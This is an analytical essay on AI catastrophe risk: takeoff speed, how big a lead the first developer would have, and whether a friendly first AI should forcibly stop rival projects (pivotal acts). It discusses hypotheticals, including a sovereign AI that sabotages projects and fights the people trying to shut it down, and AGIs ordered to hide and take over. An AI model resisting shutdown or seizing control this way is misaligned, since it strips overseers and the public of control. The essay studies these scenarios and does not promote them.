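In the toy calculation from the first section, a 5% risk per system left a 36% chance that none of 20 systems was unfriendly, and an 8% chance for 50. Suppose that every unfriendly system causes a catastrophe unless something blocks it, and that the first system, if friendly, blocks 90% of the later catastrophes. Each later system then has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that people survive 20 systems is 0.95 × 0.995¹⁹, or about 86%. This is much higher than 36%, but it still decays as more systems are built, as Dewey described, to 74% after 50 systems and 35% after 200. With the friendly system's help, the chance of survival drops below one half at about the 130th system instead of the 14th.

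The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if people stop building new systems or the risk from each new one shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each system, that chance is about 90%. Eventual catastrophe can also be certain but matter little in practice, because if the *k*th system has a risk of 5% divided by *k*, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of surviving the first million systems is still about 49%.

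All of this assumes that the systems fail independently, which they probably don't, because laboratories copy one another's methods. In the extreme case, all laboratories use one method, which has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw. Either every system is unfriendly or none is, and the chance that none is stays at 95% however many they build. In a milder case, the shared method is equally likely to give every system a 1% risk or every system a 9% risk. The average is still 5%, but the chance of no catastrophe is 48% after 20 systems and 31% after 50. So if the average risk is right, the simple calculation overstates the chance of catastrophe when laboratories share methods.

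Safeguards are less reliable in combination when they share a flaw. Four safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail together one time in sixteen if they are independent, but half the time if the same flaw defeats all four. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about safety techniques, and treats a failure common to many techniques as much more worrying than one specific to a single technique. The same problem could affect a friendly first system whose makers used the same methods as everyone else. It might miss the same dangers that its successors' makers missed, so it might block far fewer than 90% of them.

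Learning from failures should lower the risk from later systems, if people survive the early failures and can work out what went wrong. But later developers may be less careful, and Turchin and colleagues give nuclear weapons as an example. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives for their country's first bomb while assembling it. If AI follows that pattern, a 5% risk estimate could be about right for the first system and much too low for the fiftieth.

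It also isn't obvious what counts as a new system. A million copies of one model that share the same goals are closer to one draw than to a million. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues estimated that there were about a hundred AI teams, give or take a factor of ten, with about ten companies doing most of the research. If those companies share most of their methods, they might amount to only a few independent draws a year, but the draws would continue every year.

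### Safe but irrelevant

A system can be perfectly safe without making later systems any safer. A chess program, for example, won't destroy the world, but it doesn't change the chance that the next AI will be unfriendly.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of a rule that people may build only the kinds of AI that existed in 2010. Such systems can't cause a catastrophe, but the rule's "safety tax", meaning what developers give up to be safe, is so high that many of them would ignore the rule.

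Much smarter systems can also fail to make the world safer. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) imagine very intelligent AIs that leave Earth at once and harm nobody. The laboratories would then go back to building AIs, because they want ones they can use. Even perfect control over an AI might not last, since its owners would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

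A claim to have built a safe AGI is hard to assess without knowing what the AGI can do. If "safe" means only that deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, a developer can easily meet the standard by keeping the system too weak to have much effect on the world. Meeting it with a system strong enough to end the period of risk is much harder. Some alignment researchers think a developer who managed that would have solved most of the problem and could fairly easily reduce the chance of disaster much further. They compare such a system to a circuit that gives the right answer slightly more than half the time.

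The comparison assumes too much, because running such a circuit many times and taking the majority answer makes it reliable only if the errors are independent. If the remaining 50% comes from one hidden flaw in the training method, every copy of the AI has that flaw, so asking more copies doesn't help.

A safe system matters if it changes how many dangerous systems people build or how much damage those systems can do, so a capped AI that helps with alignment research can still matter.

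### Whether regulation matters more than alignment

Some people argue that if no laboratory intends pre-emption, regulation matters more than alignment, at least for survival. Governments would then have to keep dangerous developers away from the technology whether or not anyone had solved alignment. A government system able to do that could also keep everyone else away, including the leading laboratories, so people would survive even if nobody ever solved alignment. On this view, alignment is still worth having for its benefits, such as new medicines, but companies can be left to pay for it.

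The best reply is that a friendly AI can help in ways other than blocking its rivals, and so can the knowledge of how to build one. In the toy calculation, the chance that none of the *n* systems causes a catastrophe is roughly *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p*, the risk per system, is small. Halving *p* therefore helps about as much as halving *n*, and alignment research can lower *p* for every developer who uses the results.

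Suppose that 20 developers build one system each, and a new alignment method cuts each system's risk of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 1%. If all 20 adopt it, the chance of no catastrophe rises from 36% to 82%. If four refuse, it rises only to 69%, and those four account for more of the danger than the other sixteen combined. Making the method perfect for the sixteen would raise the chance to 81%, slightly less than the 82% achieved by persuading or forcing the four to use the imperfect method.

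Advocates of regulation have a strong point about developers who won't use a safe method. As the method improves, these developers account for a larger share of the remaining danger. This supports requiring developers to use alignment methods, but someone has to invent those methods first.

A method for making advanced AI friendly also makes regulators' job easier. They can allow AI that meets a standard, and most companies lose little by complying. Without the method, regulators have to keep everybody from building advanced AI permanently, and everybody has to go without its benefits. Friendly systems could also help inspectors find hidden projects and help defenders fix the weaknesses that an unfriendly AI would exploit. If governments used them that way, they would be doing something like pre-emption by legal means.

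Stopping some developers is also much easier politically than stopping all of them. A government willing to close a careless start-up might refuse to close its own leading laboratory, particularly if its army depended on that laboratory's products. But friendly systems can help only once they exist, so if unfriendly ones could come first, regulation has to work without that help for a while.

### Four survival stories

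In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could still exist in a few thousand years. They start from two premises that together imply doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful choice over our lives. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

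- *Technical plateau:* the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build an AI that powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment:* powerful AIs exist, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve their goals.
- *Oversight:* some powerful AIs do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The alignment story requires less of each AI than friendliness does, because an AI with no interest in people would be good enough. But the requirement must hold for every powerful AI for thousands of years, so a friendly first system is not enough on its own. The list has no separate story for a first system that blocks all the others, which would combine alignment for that AI with oversight for the rest.

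Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection and calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. At 10% per layer it is about 66%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. They consider 90% unreasonably optimistic and think the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens must be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither did, to bring the probability of doom down to 5%.

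Critics have argued for both higher and lower estimates. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Bochum, argued that this estimate leaves out worlds in which people can't control the many powerful AIs but the AIs keep one another in check. Counting ways to survive overestimates the danger if some are missed, and counting ways to die underestimates it for the same reason, so Dung recommends using both methods. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted a world of many AIs as a fifth story but doubted that they had overestimated the danger by much.

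Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that someone with no idea how well the layers work should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. For example, if countries fail to agree on a ban because they don't trust one another, they may fail to cooperate on oversight for the same reason. Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure can account for this, but only if people lower their estimate of each layer's chance of working after supposing that the earlier ones have failed. Assigning 50% to each of four layers out of ignorance treats them as independent.

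### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

"AI Survival Stories" also describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from getting more powerful, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) turn this worry into a general argument against safety measures. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling without the chalk would break a few bones, but falling from the greater height she could reach with it might kill her. They argue that safety measures could likewise let AI become more powerful before it fails, making the failure worse.

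1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point, where a failure could mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

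An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator or an off switch, and that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and one such lapse could be enough for disaster. As with any repeated risk, however, failure is certain only if the risk never shrinks fast enough and nobody ever ends the period of risk. If one of Dewey's four strategies might succeed within thirty years, a measure that prevents disaster for those thirty years could save everybody, even if it would have failed in the fortieth.

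The second premise is doubtful for measures that also limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues grant that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, since a falling climber could grab them. They argue that limiting the damage from a very powerful AI would be harder than preventing it, and sometimes impossible, because nobody can bring back the dead.

Judging everything by the first failure can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times deadlier. They accept this but reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist's plan. A small early disaster might make people careful enough to avoid a larger one, and a long run without accidents might attract money that brings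 the final disaster closer.

That worry is reasonable, though it depends on people drawing the right lesson from an accident. *AI Survival Stories* notes that cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. But the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. The paper calls for safety advocates to be ready to use an accident to win a ban, and a later clarification says that nobody should cause one.

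The climbing argument is strongest against safety measures that resemble chalk. If a patch makes today's model reliable enough to sell, and the revenue funds a stronger model that the patch won't work on, the patch may well do more harm than good. The argument is weaker against a method that also works on the stronger model, because such a method makes that model's more damaging failures less likely.

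The argument also doesn't apply to pausing or halting AI development, which many of the people most worried about AI now favour. When the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues appeared on an online forum, one commenter asked whether it simply assumed its conclusion, and objected that a pause or halt was the main proposal in AI safety. A lasting halt is like getting the climber down off the rock. It lowers the height from which she can fall, so the third premise is false.

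## Whether the first system would be far enough ahead to stop the others

Unless AI development halted worldwide, a friendly first AI would have to stop every developer behind it. It could do that only if it were far enough ahead, so pre-emption depends partly on the size of its lead and how quickly it can use that lead.

### Lead time and takeoff speed

Most of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists his three speeds of takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one less than that. Many people now call a takeoff fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years, which splits Bostrom's moderate category in two.

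A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that this depends on the holder's situation, since a weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an AI's lead is decisive therefore depends on what its rivals have at the time, which may include AIs that are nearly as good.

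In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, who can prevent any threat to its own position and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but one could also form more slowly, for example if everybody gradually came to accept the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

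A leader can keep others from building advanced AI without controlling everything else they do. Bostrom noted that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up in only the technologies that mattered for its security. But some of those others are governments with armies, and a leader who can block their AI programmes against their will is probably close to having a decisive strategic advantage.

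The first system's advantage depends on how long its lead is relative to the takeoff. Suppose takeoff multiplies some important ability, such as the speed of weapons research, by a thousand at a steady exponential rate, and a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | Four months from starting | 1,000 times |
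| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Five years | Nine-tenths of the way through | About 2 times |

If takeoff lasts two months, a six-month lead is probably decisive, because the leader has a superintelligence while everyone else still has roughly human-level AI. If takeoff lasts five years, the same lead makes the leader about twice as good as its nearest rival. That is a useful advantage, but three or four rivals acting together could outweigh it.

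The lead has to be long compared with both the takeoff and the time the leader then needs to stop its rivals. In all three cases the rival finishes its own takeoff six months after the leader does. If the leader needs a year to turn its superintelligence into control over other people's data centres, even the two-month takeoff isn't fast enough, unless the leader can slow the rival down in the meantime.

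The atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison. The United States was the only country that had it from 1945 to 1949, and didn't take over the world. Some people think it could have, by attacking Soviet cities in those years and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Others doubt it, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army. The United States never tried, so historians can't settle whether its four-year monopoly was a decisive advantage.

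### One project or the whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008 about whether any AI project could get far enough ahead to stop the others. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their nickname for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and goes on improving its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

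Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to building a powerful, self-improving technology. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a head start on such a technology were enough, Engelbart's team should have pulled far ahead. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

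Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of the others. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a late summary of his positions in the debate, he held that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and would then quickly make most of the improvements its hardware allowed. He thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so one project could have what it needed without the rest of the economy. On Engelbart, he answered that the mouse didn't make Engelbart much better at inventing the next mouse. He thought the output fed back into the process much more strongly when human brains took over the world, and would do so when an AI improved itself.

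He also thought that AI self-improvement, if it happened at all, would probably be fast by human standards, since a processor of the day could do about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. But he said his argument would still work if the process took two years. One commenter objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Someone replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. With a two-year takeoff, the project would have to stay secret, or at least safe from attack, the whole time.

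In the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when competitors have very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors need one another's products, share standards and find out what the others are doing. Hanson argued that the winners of the farming and industrial transitions gained a smaller advantage than earlier winners because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. He focused mostly on cumulative advantage and on one of his additions, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

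Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described AI as it later developed. The leading models came from companies with enormous budgets rather than from a small team with a deep insight, and their improvements have mostly been small and cumulative, as Hanson expected. But the companies make many of those improvements in private and increasingly use their own AI to find them, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

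Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the best-known later case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. He reasoned that many people are trying to build useful AI and will use each version as soon as it is profitable. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

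That is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's scenario. World output has recently taken more than twenty years to double, so an economy that doubles in four years would be growing faster than the world economy ever has. Christiano mainly argued that there would be no sudden jump, and he allowed that change could be very fast.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, writes that this leads many people to doubt that one project could ever out-invent everyone else combined. They expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and weaker parties forming coalitions against whoever is ahead.

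As his title indicates, Kokotajlo rejected that conclusion. One reason to agree with him is that a lead of a few months covers more progress when everything speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the normal pace, a country six months behind is missing five years' worth of technology. That is a serious gap between two armies, although it is much smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees. The Industrial Revolution is also not a very reassuring example, because a few countries used it to rule most of the others even though it was gradual and shared among many firms.

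### How followers catch up

Followers can catch up by getting more computing power, by learning the leader's methods or by stealing the leader's model.

One can convert a gap in computing power into a gap in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used in notable training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply "effective" computing power by more than ten each year, or by more than thirty counting improvements made after the main training run. A rival with the same methods but a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in about a year at the lower rate, or about eight months at the higher one. A rival with a hundredth would take twice as long. So even very large differences in hardware give a lead of only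 a year or two, provided that the rival can learn the methods and keep its own hardware growing.

Governments try to limit access to AI hardware, with mixed success. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, relays a Bloomberg report from late November 2026 that at least two data centres in China had installed some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, GB200s and GB300s, which the United States had not approved for export there. The same week, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the US tightened its rules to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad. The smuggled chips show that export controls can be evaded, though we can't tell from two data centres how much computing power got through.

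AI methods can spread faster than chips. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download, the following January, so OpenAI's lead on that idea lasted about four months. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model. Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's research without knowing how the leader did it. Even without distillation, a follower learns from a release that such a model is possible, which helps it avoid some dead ends.

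Costs also fall quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that running GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in late 2022, and that by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents, a 500-fold drop in under three years. A dangerous ability that only three companies can afford this year may therefore be within reach of hundreds of groups a few years later, and a leader that relies on pre-emption has to stop more of them each year it waits. Falling costs don't bring followers level with the leader, though, since the leader's costs fall too.

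Theft could quickly erase most of the first developer's lead in software. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if a company soon trains an AI that can take over its research, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the finished model too. A thief would still need enough computers to use what it stole.

Anthropic evidently thinks that information about methods is valuable to its competitors, and it has tried to stop what Hanson calls information leaks. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate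 other AI developers".

### How a leader could pull away

METR's findings are the best recent evidence that leads may grow. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and looked at internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. The news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

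*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also cautions that the speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

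Much of the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models rule this out. Distillation is also less useful for catching up when the best models are internal, because competitors can't train on the outputs of models that only Anthropic's staff can use. A developer that wanted a longer lead could stop releasing its best models, but it would lose the revenue from them.

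Whether this kind of speed-up extends the leader's lead depends on whether rivals get it too. Suppose a rival starts six months behind, and the leader's pace then doubles. The table shows progress in months at the old pace.

| What the rival does | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same moment | 6 | 3 months |
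| Doubles its pace six months later | 12 | 6 months |
| Stays at the old pace | 18 | 18 months |

If everyone speeds up together, the lead shrinks to three months, even though the gap in ability stays the same. If only the leader speeds up, the lead triples in a year. METR's data don't show which is happening. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 1.9, which could suggest that Anthropic is pulling away. But METR offered two other explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making its recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

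Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software, and AI researchers are speeding up only the software. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, computing power grows 4.5 times a year and software improvements are worth another nine times, so on a logarithmic scale software accounts for about 59% of progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range is about two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.
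2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula, the amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra stresses that the last figure is very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, though people's impressions of how much a tool helps them aren't a very good check. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to living in a time warp where you get ten days of work done for every day that passes outside.

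This calculation partly favours a company trying to shut out its rivals. The leader's own models supply the labour, so it gets more than anyone else, and better models then supply even more. Cotra finds that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But on the same assumptions, ten times the labour only doubles the pace of software progress, and doubling the pace again would take four times as much labour, or more as ideas get harder to find. Computing power for experiments matters just as much as labour, and a company cannot copy data centres the way it can copy AI researchers.

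### Forecasts of the takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its recent forecasts have changed a good deal. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier.

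After METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues calculated in the November update that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI. (The result is the same if the overall figure is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9.) That put the world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

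All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of the simpler models they consulted, by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep the acceleration going.

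Christiano has also changed his view of the timing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes him among the people who reconsidered after METR's findings. He now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This is consistent with the 2018 argument, since progress can be both continuous and very fast, but "slow takeoff" is no longer a good summary of his view.

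These pieces of evidence are not independent, because Lifland and colleagues name METR's findings as the largest single influence on their update, and Cotra works at METR. Most of the evidence METR relied on is also secret. The forecasters said they wrote their update in a hurry, and they could not firmly explain why their previous model had been wrong, which is a reason for some doubt about the new one. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

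On the other side, several weaker methods give similar dates. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and got a date of late 2027. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. METR also had reason to think that the public might be learning of the situation late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

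### The lead to expect

A reasonable guess is that the first developer to reach the threshold would be a few months to a year ahead of its closest rivals. DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1-preview, and a tenfold difference in computing power equals eight months to a year of growth at recent rates. The lead could be shorter if a rival steals the model, or if two companies automate their research at about the same time. It could be longer if the leader automates its research first and keeps its best models to itself.

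If the takeoff lasts five years, such a lead is far too short. The leader could then pre-empt the others only by getting help from governments or persuading its rivals, and the many-AI strategies would be more realistic. If the takeoff lasts two months, a six-month lead would probably be enough, and Yudkowsky's premise about the first AI past the threshold would be roughly right, even though the path to the threshold was more gradual than he expected. The November forecasts suggest something in between, perhaps about a year. For a takeoff of that length, the first table gives a leader with a six-month lead an advantage of about 32 times. Whether that is decisive depends on what the advantage is in. It might be more than enough to break into a rival's computers but far too little to defeat a country with nuclear weapons.

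The first system could plausibly be far enough ahead to stop the others, but a developer should not rely on this. The developer may not know how far ahead it is, because its rivals also have unreleased models and keep their evidence secret. A company that believed it was a year ahead but was really six weeks ahead could start a conflict it could not win.

Evidence from the other leading companies would help most. A decisive lead would look much less likely if METR repeated its study at two or three of them and found that they had all sped up about as much as Anthropic. It would look much more likely if only one company had, and its internal models were moving further ahead of what anyone else could build. It would also matter if the pace kept doubling while computing power grew at its usual rate, since that would mean a shortage of chips for experiments wasn't holding the leader back. A confirmed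 theft of a leading model would count strongly against long leads, and so would a rival matching a secret breakthrough within weeks of its discovery.

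## Whether the first system could and should be used to stop the others

Even if the first advanced AI is friendly and far enough ahead to stop every other developer, someone must still decide that it should. That could be the AI itself or its owners. Other people may object, perhaps by force and before the AI is finished.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Using the first system to stop the others would usually count as a pivotal act. In the strict sense, a pivotal act is one whose benefits will still be large in a billion years, because it secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely. Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, such as building an AI that turns everything within its reach into paper clips. "Pivotal" used to cover both kinds of event, but by late 2021 alignment researchers were using it only for good ones.

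They keep the definition narrow because people have a motive to broaden it. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant may prefer to study how driverless trucks cause unemployment, because anyone can be sure of finishing that paper. The applicant can always connect it to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but the paper would be one tiny influence on the risk of extinction among thousands.

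An AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance doesn't qualify either. It would speed up mathematics, and some of the results might help alignment research, but everyone would go on building other AIs as before. Scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the emulations at high speed does qualify, because it would completely change the researchers' chances of solving alignment, even though they might still fail.

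Most people now use "pivotal act" more loosely, to mean one AI project forcibly shutting down all the others. Such a shutdown is not necessarily a pivotal act in the strict sense, and would not be one if the winners went on to set up a permanent tyranny.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI. He says he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He also argues that no *weak* pivotal act exists, and the safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts this claim in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). An AI that can prevent everyone else from building an AGI is too powerful to be safe through weakness, so its safety has to depend on its goals or on whom it obeys.

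### An AI that decides or an AI that obeys

Whether a sovereign AI stops other projects depends on its own values. An obedient AI acts only on its owners' orders, so whether it stops them depends on whether its owners are willing to give the order and whether anyone else accepts their right to give it.

A sovereign AI could have excellent values and still end up at war with the people it is protecting. In the discussion under alignment researcher Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), one reader imagined an AI that correctly decides it must sabotage dangerous projects, although most of the public doesn't believe in the danger. People are furious and try to shut it down. The AI knows that humanity may die out if it loses, so it fights and wins. An AI with a conscience might refuse to fight, but then it couldn't stop the projects, and if it did fight, few people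 would still call it good.

This problem largely disappears if the public already wants the projects stopped. So even people who trust a sovereign AI's values have a reason to persuade the public of the danger first.

If an AI is obedient, its owners' opinions seem to matter a great deal. One of Critch's readers doubted this, arguing that sensible owners would ask their AI what to do, and that a friendly AI would persuade them for or against a pivotal act depending on which was best, so their earlier opinions would hardly matter.

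But this assumes that the AI knows the answer and the owners listen. Herd points out that the first AGIs will be only slightly smarter than people and will have to guess at their rivals' plans and abilities. Ordering one to "do the right thing" doesn't help much, because somebody has to specify whose idea of right it should follow. And owners who want power can tell an obedient AI to stop objecting.

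### Herd's argument that somebody must act first

Herd's essay is about what happens if alignment succeeds and the result is obedient AI. His argument goes roughly like this.

1. The first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders.
2. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first owner won't be able to stop all the other projects cleanly. It would have to break into their systems and then monitor everyone, which could fail or lead to nuclear war, and it may not dare to try.
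3. AGIs will therefore spread to more and more owners, and will become able to improve themselves without human help.
4. Eventually an owner will order an AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Whoever does this first will probably win.
5. That owner is likely to be one of the worst, because decent people will hesitate for longer before risking mass destruction.

The result is extinction or a permanent dystopia, even though every AGI obeyed its owner. Two days after publishing the essay, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups to control AGIs would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs spread.

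Herd argues fairly convincingly that the first AGIs will be obedient. He thinks obedience is easier to build than good values and lets owners correct mistakes along the way. He also expects people who run AI projects to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. One reader answered that the leading companies already sell AI that refuses malicious requests, and that voters will insist on such refusals once the alternative includes serious cybercrime. But a model that refuses its customers' orders may still follow its owner's. Another reader noted that anyone with a copy of an open-source model can easily strip out its values.

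A company that owned the first advanced AI probably wouldn't use it to stop the others. One reader pointed out that breaking into other countries' computers is illegal and that the leading laboratories mostly obey the law, and saw no sign that any of them was planning a pivotal act. Governments are more likely to try, since keeping adversaries from getting dangerous weapons is part of their job. But the same reader thought nobody should be more than about 80% confident that the US government would block every adversary in time. The government would be uncertain how far the others had got, and it never tried to stop the Soviet atomic bomb by force.

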